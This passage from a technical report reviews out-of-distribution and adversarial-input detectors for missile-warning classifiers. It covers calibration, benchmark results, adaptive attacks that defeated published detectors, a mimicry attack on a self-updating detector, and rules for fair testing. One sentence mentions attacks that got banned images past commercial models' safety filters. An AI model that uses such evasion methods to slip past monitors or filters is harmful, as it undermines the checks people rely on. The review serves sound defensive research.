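Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, choosing a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded, so they needed no knowledge of the attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the threshold was 0.0029, because turning a digit into pure black and white hardly affects the classifier's output. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, it was 1.14, because simplifying an ordinary photograph often changes the class that the classifier predicts. With that threshold, simplifying an image can shift more than half of the total probability from one class to another without the detector flagging it.

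The detector only roughly met the 5% target on images that were not used to set the threshold. It flagged 3.98% of ordinary digits, 4.93% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 8.33% of photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The ImageNet threshold was set using only about 450 ordinary photographs, so it could be well off by chance. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each class the classifier can choose, and their verifier flagged between 5.13% and 5.55% of ordinary images on three collections.

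Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, gives a guarantee that takes the size of the sample into account. Designers set aside n ordinary inputs that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and score them. A new input then gets the conformal p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The system flags the input when p is at most 0.05. In this example, 19 ordinary calibration tracks have energies of −4.1, −5.6, −6.2, −6.8, −7.1, −7.3, −7.7, −8.0, −8.2, −8.5, −8.8, −9.1, −9.3, −9.6, −9.9, −10.2, −10.6, −11.0 and −11.7. Five new tracks arrive. One is the ordinary glare track from before, and the other four are unfamiliar. The first unfamiliar one is the strange track with an energy of −3.0.

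| New track | Energy | Calibration tracks at least as high | p-value | Flag at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glare | −9.0 | 11 | 0.60 | No |
| Unfamiliar track 1 | −3.0 | 0 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Unfamiliar track 2 | −6.0 | 2 | 0.15 | No |
| Unfamiliar track 3 | −6.5 | 3 | 0.20 | No |
| Unfamiliar track 4 | −8.6 | 10 | 0.55 | No |

The guarantee holds because a new ordinary track from the same source as the 19 calibration tracks is as likely as any of them to have the highest energy. The detector flags the new track only if it has the highest energy of the 20, so the chance of a false flag is 1 in 20. By the same reasoning, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration tracks.

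The guarantee holds only if the new tracks come from the same source as the old ones. If engineers calibrate in winter and the sun later strikes cloud tops at a different angle, or if a new satellite takes over, ordinary tracks may score higher and the detector may flag more than 5% of them. The guarantee also covers only mistaken flags on ordinary tracks. It doesn't ensure that the detector will catch suspicious ones, and in the example it missed three of the four unfamiliar tracks.

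### Two measures of a detector

Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of suspicious inputs that the detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs that it flags, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen suspicious input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector gets 100%, and one that scores at random gets 50%.

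Pairing each of the four unfamiliar tracks in the example with each of the 19 calibration tracks makes 76 pairs. Unfamiliar track 1 has a higher energy than all 19 calibration tracks, track 2 than 17, track 3 than 16 and track 4 than 9. The unfamiliar track therefore has the higher energy in 61 of the 76 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 80%. Even with that AUROC, the detector missed three of the four unfamiliar tracks at the 5% threshold.

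AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no crew could use, so papers usually also report an error rate at a single threshold. One natural choice is the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the suspicious ones. With only four suspicious tracks, the detector has to catch all of them, which requires lowering the threshold to −8.6. It would then flag 10 of the 19 ordinary tracks, or 53%.

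Research on unfamiliar inputs generally uses the same name, often shortened to FPR95, for a different quantity. Liu and colleagues count ordinary inputs as the "positives", so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it correctly accepts 95% of ordinary ones. In this report's terms, that is the miss rate at a 5% false positive rate, which is 75% in the example. The figures below use this miss rate.

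### Results on photographs

Lee and Kang compared detectors on 11 networks trained on ImageNet (1,000 categories of photograph) and six trained on CIFAR-100 (100 categories of small photograph). The unfamiliar images came from other collections and were either "near", with content much like the training images, or "far", such as close-ups of textures. None of the detectors in this table needed examples of unfamiliar images. Each cell gives the average AUROC, then the share of unfamiliar images that the detector missed while flagging 5% of ordinary ones.

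| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 77% / 73% | 85% / 54% | 78% / 79% | 75% / 84% |
| Energy | 72% / 73% | 79% / 57% | 79% / 78% | 77% / 82% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 80% / 64% | 92% / 34% | 75% / 82% | 81% / 69% |
| VarRatio | 82% / 60% | 94% / 29% | 77% / 81% | 83% / 69% |

The near columns matter more for missile warning, since a new missile would probably resemble older ones. In those columns, even the best of these detectors missed 60% of the unfamiliar images. The ranking of the methods also differs between the two collections, so the designers of a warning system could not rely on a benchmark of photographs to choose a method.

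A ranking of detection scores on one network may not hold on another. When Liu and colleagues introduced the energy score, its average miss rate on a CIFAR-10 network was 33%, compared with 51% for the top-class probability. On Lee and Kang's ImageNet networks, the energy score did worse than the top-class probability on average, and its AUROC ranged from 52.5%, barely better than chance, to 90.4% depending on the network.

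Detectors can do much better when designers tune them on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues reduced the energy score's miss rate on CIFAR-10 to 3.3% by retraining the network with a huge, varied collection of web images as the unfamiliar examples. Nobody has a comparable collection of unfamiliar infrared tracks, though simulation might supply part of one.

Lee and Kang found a problem with how such gains are usually reported. Researchers often tune a detector on half of an unfamiliar collection and test it on the other half, so it may learn to recognise that collection instead of novelty in general. Lee and Kang repeated the test on collections not used for tuning. One detector, a simple formula fitted to the network's features, missed 5% of unfamiliar ImageNet images in the usual test and 35% in the new one. On CIFAR-100 its miss rate rose from 26% to 80%, and its AUROC on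 the unseen collections was 74.7%, lower than that of VarRatio, which involves no tuning. Tuning a single constant on the benchmark's designated validation collection did not inflate results in this way.

For missile warning, this is a reason not to trust a detector just because it recognises the odd tracks its developers collected or simulated. A fairer test would leave out a whole type of missile or natural event during tuning and then measure how often the detector flags it.

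Newer models trained on much more data still have this difficulty. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on photographs and their captions. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the detector reached an AUROC of 84% on NINCO, one of the near collections, but missed 61% of the images. It did better with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, missing 37%. Infrared tracks have no comparable set of captions for such a model to learn from.

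Adversarial inputs seem easier to catch when the attacker does not try to evade the detector. Feature squeezing caught 98% of successful attacks on digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, averaged over up to eleven attack methods. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 98% of the images from the most refined attacks, which make very small changes, but only 21% of those from the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that changes the whole image in one crude step. Xu and colleagues suspect that squeezing does not remove the larger changes. Aldahdooh and colleagues found a similar gap with a detector that was allowed to flag 10% of ordinary images. It was at least 90% accurate against every attack except projected gradient descent, which repeats many small steps. Against that attack, its accuracy averaged about 65%.

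Tests by Zhou and colleagues show how much batch size matters. A good earlier method detected 91% of batches of 100 altered images but only 59% of batches of 20. Their own method detected essentially every batch of ten altered images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where each pixel's brightness changed by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. The two 2026 papers by Vashagh and Razavi-Far measure detection only against attackers who also target the detector, which greatly lowers the figures.

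### Radar and infrared data

A photograph of a dog differs from a missile track in nearly every respect that these methods use. A track follows a single point of heat and has little shape or texture. VarRatio uses the spread of an input's distances to a hundred or a thousand classes, but a warning classifier may have only two, which would leave only two distances to compare. If the archive holds only a few dozen real launches, estimates of the missile class's average and spread would also be uncertain.

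Some of the closer work uses synthetic aperture radar, which builds detailed pictures of the ground from the echoes that a moving radar collects. *GEPC* (2026) applies a generative model trained on ordinary photographs to such pictures, without retraining it on radar data. It treats empty sea as familiar and pictures with a ship in them as unfamiliar. This is a neat way to find ships, but missile warning is a different task, because ordinary missiles are part of the familiar data and the detector has to pick out the strange ones.

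*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) also uses unfamiliarity to find radar targets. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and it tends to rebuild inputs unlike its training data poorly. The paper reports that the method worked under several kinds of noise. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) points out that radar pictures contain less information than photographs, so an effective adversarial alteration often has to be more visible. That might make altered radar pictures easier to flag than altered photographs.

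The most useful radar experiment for this question comes from US Navy and Air Force laboratories. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks to recognise ten types of vehicle from simulated radar pictures with heavy added noise. They then set a nearest-neighbour detector to flag 1% of ordinary inputs. On new pictures of the same kind, it flagged 1.3% to 1.6%, depending on the network, which is close to the target.

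On other data, the detector flagged far more than its 1% target. It flagged 16% to 32% of real radar pictures of the same ten vehicle types, and 48% to 92% of the simulated pictures without the added noise. When the radar looked down from a steeper angle, the detector flagged 82% to 96%. It also correctly flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise. An infrared detector calibrated on simulated launches might likewise flag far more real launches than its target rate.

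The networks correctly labelled 92% to 98% of the flagged simulated pictures without noise. On the real pictures, they were less accurate on flagged pictures (52% to 78% correct) than on the rest (76% to 92%). But the counts imply that the detector did not flag between 44% and 77% of the real pictures that the networks got wrong. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is a poor guide to whether the classifier can do its task.

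Comparable public tests on infrared missile tracks do not seem to exist, but the radar result is still relevant to what a crew could infer from a flag. The detector might flag a real launch of a new type of missile that the classifier had labelled correctly, and miss a familiar-looking track with the wrong label.

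## What happened when attackers took the detectors into account?

Most of the high detection rates for adversarial images in the last section come from attacks that targeted only the classifier. An opponent who suspects that a missile-warning system has a detector would try to fool both, which makes the attack adaptive. Let x′ be the altered input, f(x′) the label that the classifier gives it, s(x′) the detector's suspicion score and τ the threshold. An attacker who ignores the detector looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier choose a wrong label t. An adaptive attacker looks for the smallest change that satisfies

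f(x′) = t and s(x′) ≤ τ.

An adaptive attacker has to fool the detector as well as the classifier, and so has to change the input at least as much as an attacker who ignores the detector. The difference between the two changes is the protection the detector adds. A detector would be valuable if evading it took such a large change that the missile could no longer reach its target. Researchers have measured this added protection on photographs since 2017 and have usually found it to be small.

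### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017 several groups had turned to detecting altered images because they had mostly failed to make classifiers label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and bypassed all ten.

They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. In missile-warning terms, a zero-knowledge attacker disguises a launch to fool the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how engineers trained it, but does not have the detector itself. This attacker trains a copy on similar data, designs the disguise against the copy and hopes it also works on the original. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector, including all its settings.

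Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had reported. The designers had often tested them on older, weaker attacks, while Carlini and Wagner used a stronger one. Against the perfect-knowledge attacker, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of the ten detectors was a handwritten-digit classifier retrained with an additional class, "altered". It recognised 98.5% of altered digits from the zero-knowledge attacker, but the perfect-knowledge attack succeeded on every digit. For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained one network on each half, attacked the first and tried the results on the second. The attack still worked 98% of the time, so keeping the detector secret gave little protection against someone who could train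 a similar one. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the method was weak even before the attacks were adapted to it, since catching 70% of altered images meant flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

Another detector compared an input's internal features with those of training examples that had the same label and flagged inputs in sparsely populated regions. It worked on digits against the zero-knowledge attacker. On CIFAR-10, however, the altered image lay in a denser region than the original 80% of the time, so the detector usually scored it as less suspicious than the original.

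The most resistant of the ten detectors switched off random parts of the classifier, repeated the classification (30 times in the re-test) and flagged inputs whose answers varied. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs from the zero-knowledge attacker. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered inputs. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that the detector was fairly robust. They traced the failure to how they had set up the search, changed it, and then fooled the classifier and the detector together 98% of the time.

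Feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's answers on an input and on a simplified copy, was not among the ten. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that defeated it with small changes to the input, whether it used one kind of simplification or several. The same paper tested running several detectors side by side, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. The combination was not significantly harder to beat than the individual detectors.

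### Why the signs disappeared

The detectors relied on traits that altered images happened to have. For example, the standard collection of handwritten digits places each digit in the middle of a black square, so pixels near the edge are almost always exactly zero. Attack programs spread faint changes over the whole picture, including the edge. One detector used a statistical summary that gave great weight to edge pixels, and it separated altered digits from ordinary ones very well. But an attacker could avoid detection by leaving the edge alone, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference on photographs, which have no black border.

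A missile-warning detector could fail for a similar reason. If it were trained on simulated disguises, it might learn to recognise some quirk of the simulation software. It would then score well in tests that used the same software but miss a real disguise.

The attacker can also try to fool the detector along with the classifier. An attack program searches for changes that raise a number, normally one that measures how strongly the classifier favours the wrong label. An adaptive attacker uses a number that also rises as the input looks more ordinary to the detector. In the last section's example of feature squeezing, the classifier called a track harmless with a probability of 0.97, but only 0.15 after smoothing, for a suspicion score of 1.64. An adaptive attacker would look for a track that the classifier calls harmless both before and after smoothing. If the probabilities were 0.97 and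 0.95, each class's probability would change by 0.02 and the score would be only 0.04. The classifier would still be wrong, but the detector would have no reason to flag the track.

Detectors that were neural networks did worst in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Carlini and Wagner found this unsurprising, since an attacker who can fool one network can usually fool two. They concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial images from ordinary ones. This does not prove that no such property exists, which would need a theoretical argument.

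### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

After 2017, designers began to attack their own defences before publishing them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The designers of each had claimed that it could resist attackers who knew how it worked. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to the input most increases the chance of the wrong label. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless or misleading, so the attack programs failed and the defences looked strong, although inputs that could defeat them still existed. With better ways to estimate the direction, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

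One of the six was a detector that measured how an input's distances to its neighbours were distributed. Its designers had tried an adaptive attack, which failed, and argued that the detector was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues found that it missed altered images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. A warning system most needs a detector for these confidently mislabelled inputs.

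Two defences performed as well as claimed in the re-test. Both used adversarial training, which means generating altered images throughout training and teaching the classifier to label them correctly. With the stronger defence, the classifier still labelled 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale.

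By 2020 the designers of nearly every new defence tested it against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, at least in part, using well-known techniques. All but one of the design teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

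Five of the thirteen defenses included a detector. One added random noise to an image many times and flagged the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much. Its designers claimed it caught 71.4% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that common attacks leave one of two signs. Some attacks seek the smallest possible change and stop just past the border between two classes, where a little noise restores the original label. Others raise the wrong class's score as far as they can, which produces abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for class scores like those of an ordinary photograph of the wrong class, and detection fell to 17%. When they also took the noise into account, detection fell to 0%, below the share of ordinary photographs that the detector flags.

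Another detector used both signs, flagging an image if noise changed the classifier's answer or if the image lay too far from the border with another class. Tramèr and colleagues found altered images that passed both checks, even though images close to a border are usually sensitive to noise. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got every attacked image wrong and the detector flagged none of them.

Only one of the thirteen defences worked on something other than images, and its input, recorded speech, is the closest in form to a missile track. It protected speech recognition by comparing the transcript of the first part of a recording with the corresponding part of the full transcript. The two roughly agree for ordinary recordings, but they diverged for recordings altered by earlier attacks. A warning system could run a similar check by classifying the first half of a track and then the whole track.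 Tramèr and colleagues evaded the speech detector every time by making the partial and full recordings produce matching wrong transcripts.

One detector partly withstood an attack designed to defeat it. It used a separate network for each class, trained to reject images altered to pass as that class. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that its designers "seemed to have done everything right", and they expected their own attack to fail. They then found that the designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool the networks of all the wrong classes, although an attacker has to fool only the network for the class that the classifier picks. Correcting this lowered the share of attacked photographs that the system handled correctly from 30% to 11%, at a false positive rate of 5%. In a second version of the system, the share fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training of a plain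 classifier achieves. Longer and repeated attacks lowered the figures by only about one more percentage point, which suggests that the remaining protection is real.

### Detectors in 2026

The newest tests confirm that the standard detection scores fail when an attacker targets them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran adaptive attacks on four of these scores and on their own verifier, a second network that checks the classifier's label, assuming an attacker with full knowledge. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector. STL-10 is another small collection of photographs of objects, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

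| Detector | Limit on the attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | Each pixel | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Energy | Each pixel | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | Each pixel | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Formula fitted to internal features | Each pixel | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Verifier | Each pixel | 57% | 57% | 51% |
| Verifier | Total change | 96% | 95% | 38% |

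On CIFAR-10 the first four detectors had an AUROC between 0.6% and 3%, so they almost always rated altered photographs as less suspicious than ordinary ones. Reversing the detector to flag inputs that look unusually normal would not solve the problem, because the attacker could aim for a typical score instead of an extremely low one.

The verifier did much better because of adversarial training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also trained a version without examples aimed at the verifier itself. On CIFAR-10, 99.8% of attacks got past that version, while 53.8% got past the full one in the same comparison. Adversarial training also accounts for the defences that survived in 2018 and the detector that partly held in 2020.

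Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. The verifier learned from attacks that limited the change to each pixel. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the total change to the picture instead, about 95% of attacks got past it on two of the three collections. Designers of a warning classifier would need to predict how an opponent might alter a track, and they might be wrong.

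The rates near 50% also deserve caution because the verifier's designers ran the attacks themselves. Their three attack procedures gave nearly identical results on each collection, which is reassuring, but all three limited the change to each pixel, and two finished their search much as the training attack did. The detector that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 had also passed its designers' test before a better-aimed attack cut its performance by almost two-thirds. The verifier paper is from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to attack the verifier.

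Even if the rates are right and the verifier catches 43% of attacks on average, a careful attacker can evade it more often. Someone with a copy of the verifier can test each disguise before using it and keep only those that raise no flag.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested *GraphRectify*, their method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, with four attacks that targeted both the detector and the classifier. On average, the transferred detector did better than one trained from scratch on the new classifier, though training from scratch remained competitive when data were scarce. The comparison is useful to an engineer who has to replace a classifier, but it is less informative about whether either detector would be good enough to rely on.

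Zhou and colleagues report that *USAD*, their test for whole batches of inputs, withstood an adaptive attack they designed. This would be a marked improvement on early tests of this kind. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner found that a similar test could not distinguish 100 altered digits from ordinary ones, even though nobody had designed the alterations to evade it. It also failed on 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 photographs. Later versions improved by comparing the classifier's internal features.

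*USAD* relies partly on altered images lying near the border between classes, which Tramèr and colleagues had shown is a by-product of certain attacks. In a more convincing test, an independent team would make each altered image resemble an ordinary member of the wrong class and give the whole batch an ordinary spread of features. Zhou and colleagues describe a recent detector based on diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, as vulnerable to adaptive attacks that use the same kind of model.

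The weakness extends beyond detectors and simple classifiers. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques known for over a decade to mislead six commercial models that read images and text, and to get banned images past their safety filters.

### A mimicry experiment

Adversarial attacks change the label a classifier gives an ordinary input. An opponent with a new missile instead needs to make an unfamiliar input look familiar. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested this on a detector that updates itself while in use. "Adaptive" in the title describes the detector, not the attacker.

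Engineers let detectors update themselves because ordinary inputs change over time. In Balachandran's tests, a detector calibrated once on training data was supposed to flag 10% of ordinary inputs but flagged 19.4%. Updating can also make a detector worse, because it stores inputs it has classified as unfamiliar and compares later inputs with them, so its mistakes affect later classifications. When unfamiliar inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90% of the stored "unfamiliar" examples were ordinary, and the detector's AUROC fell by an average of 16 percentage points even though no attacker was involved.

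Balachandran's remedy was to store an input only if it looked extreme compared with a fixed set of ordinary examples that engineers collect before the detector goes into use. The share of wrongly stored examples then stayed at or below about 11%, and the detector flagged fewer than 10% of ordinary inputs on average.

The mimicry experiment tested this improved detector against an attacker who could see the features, the reserve and the detector's code, but controlled only the unfamiliar inputs. For each of these inputs, the attack found the nearest ordinary example in the reserve and moved the input's features part of the way towards it. Balachandran ran 72 tests at each attack strength, on twelve combinations of data and network.

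| How far the features moved towards an ordinary example | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 61.5% | 5.8% |
| A quarter of the way | 21.6% | 4.9% |
| Half of the way | 4.1% | 4.5% |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| Nine tenths of the way | 0.4% | 4.5% |

Moving the features a quarter of the way removed almost two-thirds of the detections. From the halfway point on, the detector flagged unfamiliar inputs less often than ordinary ones. The guarantee on false positives held throughout, and the false positive rate fell slightly. A warning crew that judged its detector by the number of false positives would therefore think it was working well while it missed nearly all the unfamiliar inputs.

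Balachandran's experiment makes the attacker's job easier in one respect, because it changed the features directly instead of constructing real inputs that produce them. Tramèr and colleagues did construct such inputs for photographs, altering images so that their features matched those of ordinary images from another class. A missile designer would need to find a motor burn that produces the right features, and physics might not allow one. In another respect the experiment understates the threat, because the attack moved each input in a straight line towards its nearest ordinary neighbour. An attacker who searched for the least detectable combination of features might need to move the inputs less.

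### Rules for a fair test

These failures led to rules for testing defences, most of which developers could apply to a warning classifier. Developers should first state what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. Athalye and colleagues argue that a realistic test should at least tell the attacker the network's design and training method and let the attacker submit inputs to it.

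The designers then have to attack the finished system. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if it is constructed after the defence is completely specified, so any later change to the defence requires a new attack. A warning classifier would need a new test after every update for a new foreign weapon or satellite.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that people must design each attack by hand for the specific defence. Four of the thirteen defences they studied had also been tested with AutoAttack, the best automated tool of the time. AutoAttack only partly broke two of these four, while their own attacks broke both completely. It could not be applied directly to detectors. They also give an informal rule that, for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A list of defeated attacks is therefore poor evidence that a detector is strong.

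An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the attack. Athalye and colleagues list checks for this. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, since they could replace the whole input. An attacker who knows everything about the system should do at least as well as one who knows little, and random guessing should not find inputs that a guided search misses. Tramèr and colleagues applied the first check to the speech detector. Its designers' attack could change a recording without limit but still failed some of the time, so the attack had to be flawed.

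Carlini and Wagner also recommend that designers report the detection rate together with the false positive rate, and give the detection rate at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags ordinary inputs, or useless if it flags many of them. Carlini and Wagner also recommend testing on more than one dataset, because several detectors that worked on digits failed on photographs. When a test includes several attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as safe only if it survives all of them, instead of reporting an average for each attack, because a real attacker would choose whichever attack works.

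Seven of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study came without code, and they want designers to publish their code so that others can attack it. The Space Force could hardly do that with a warning classifier because of military secrecy, but it could give the full system to a separate team with security clearance and ask them to find disguises that get past it. The team should not report to the developers, since designers who attacked their own defences repeatedly missed attacks that outsiders then found.

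### What an adaptive attack costs

Defenders of detection can argue that a detector is still useful if it makes attacks harder. The table shows how much larger the attacker's changes to the input had to be in several of the tests by Carlini and Wagner and by Tramèr and colleagues. For images, the figure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. For speech, it is the largest change to any point of the recording, on a scale with 65,536 levels.

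| Detector | Data | Fooling the classifier alone | Fooling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads internal features | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density of similar training examples | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
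| Comparison of partial and full transcripts | Speech | 41 | 46 |

Two of the detectors nearly doubled the change attackers had to make to digits, enough that a person might begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, the random switching made the required change about five times larger, but the altered photographs still looked the same as the originals.

In missile warning, the size of an attacker's change matters because a rocket motor can vary its burn only so far before the missile loses range or accuracy. A detector that forces the change to be 10% larger would rarely push it past that limit, but one that forces it to be five times larger might. The change shouldn't be judged by whether a person would notice it, because an operator may never see a track that the software labels harmless.

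Random switching also made a stolen copy of the detector less useful. The attacker does not know which parts will be off, so the disguise has to work for nearly any selection. According to Carlini and Wagner, this makes the perfect-knowledge attack almost as hard as attacking a system the attacker cannot inspect. They considered randomness the most promising direction for research. By 2020, however, Tramèr and colleagues had defeated two newer detectors that relied on random noise, reducing their detection rate to 0% with changes no larger than the detectors' designers had allowed for.

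The effort an attack takes is a weaker protection than the size of the change the attacker must make. Athalye and colleagues argue that raising an attack's computing time from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. Attacks mainly take expert time, since each new detector needs its own attack, and Tramèr and colleagues had to try several ideas before some of theirs worked. That may discourage a spammer or a petty fraudster, but a state that spends years developing a missile could employ a few specialists to study the warning system the missile has to get past. A disguise built into the motor would then work for every missile of that type.

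## Is detecting an attack easier in principle than classifying correctly under attack?

Attackers have got past nearly every detector they planned for, but that doesn't rule out a better detector in the future. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves that a detector that reliably catches altered inputs could, in principle, be turned into a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly, as long as the changes are no more than half as large. Detection is therefore easier than classification by at most a factor of two in the size of the change.

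### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem needs a way to measure how far an attacker has moved an input. The measure must obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another directly is never longer than going through a third. Let ε be the largest change that the designers want to withstand. For each input, the system either gives a label or abstains. It is robust on an original input x if it meets two conditions:

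- It labels x itself correctly, without abstaining.
- For every input within ε of x, it gives the correct label or abstains.

The first condition excludes a system that abstains on everything.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. Tramèr's classifier first runs the system on x̂ and returns any label it gives. If the system abstains, the classifier searches all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system does label, and returns that label. The proof that this label is correct has three steps.

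1. The search always finds something, because x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system labels x.
2. Any input x′ that the search finds lies within ε of x, because d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
3. The system gives no wrong label to any input within ε of x, so the label of x′ is correct.

The classifier can fail only on inputs where the system is not robust, so if the system is robust to changes up to ε on 75% of inputs, the classifier labels at least 75% of them correctly under changes up to ε/2.

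For example, suppose a single number, brightness, describes each track, and ε is 10. A real missile has a brightness of 50. The system labels tracks from 46 to 55 as missiles, abstains on the rest of the range from 40 to 60, and labels anything below 40 harmless. If an attacker dims the missile by 5, to 45, the system abstains. The classifier searches within 5 of that value, from 40 to 50, finds labelled tracks only between 46 and 50, and correctly returns "missile". If the attacker dims the missile by 8, to 42, the search runs from 37 to 47, and the nearest labelled track lies just below 40. The classifier may then return "harmless", whereas the original system would still abstain, so the detector's advantage is for changes between 5 and 10.

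Tramèr compares detecting an attack to detecting errors in a transmitted message, and classifying correctly under attack to correcting those errors. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. For example, if a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped copies of each bit but can correct only one.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust to changes of up to ε/2 can be made into a detector that is robust to changes of up to ε. The detector flags any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and gets a wrong label. The point halfway between x and the altered input is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that point correctly, so the detector finds the disagreement and flags the altered input. The detector also flags ordinary inputs near a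 border between classes. The best classifier of 2022 labelled about 79% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by 4 steps out of 255. A detector built from it would withstand changes of 8 steps, but it would flag or mislabel the other 21% of photographs even when nobody had altered them.

Neither detecting an attack nor classifying correctly under attack works if missile and glare tracks are too similar. Suppose a missile has a brightness of 50 and glare often has a brightness of 58. An attacker who can change the missile's brightness by up to 10 can make it identical to glare. A system that abstains at 58 would flag ordinary glare, and one that answers "harmless" would miss the missile.

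### Checking published claims

Nobody uses Tramèr's classifier, because its search takes too much computation. The search is trivial when each track is a single number, but a track with 50 readings that can each take 10 values has 10⁵⁰ variants. Neural networks divide that space so irregularly that no known method can efficiently find a labelled point or prove that none exists. The theorem therefore leaves open whether detecting an attack is easier than classifying correctly under attack for a computer with limited time.

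It does show that detection needs about as much training data as classification, because the search uses only the finished detector and needs no more data. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers are limited by data, not computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of its own training photographs, but it does much worse on new ones. A very strong claim about a detector therefore implies a classifier that nobody has managed to build, even without a limit on computing time.

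Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. For each one, he calculated the share of inputs for which the system labelled the original correctly and either flagged or correctly labelled the altered versions. He compared that share with the accuracy of the best existing classifier against changes half as large. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Data | Handled correctly, as claimed | Best classifier, half the change |
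|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for altered images | Digits | 98% | 94% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| *A General Framework* | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 10% |
| Shift in scores under random noise | CIFAR-10 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67% | 54% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed performance would have required a classifier better than any that existed. Either the designers had unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their detectors were weaker than they believed. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks.

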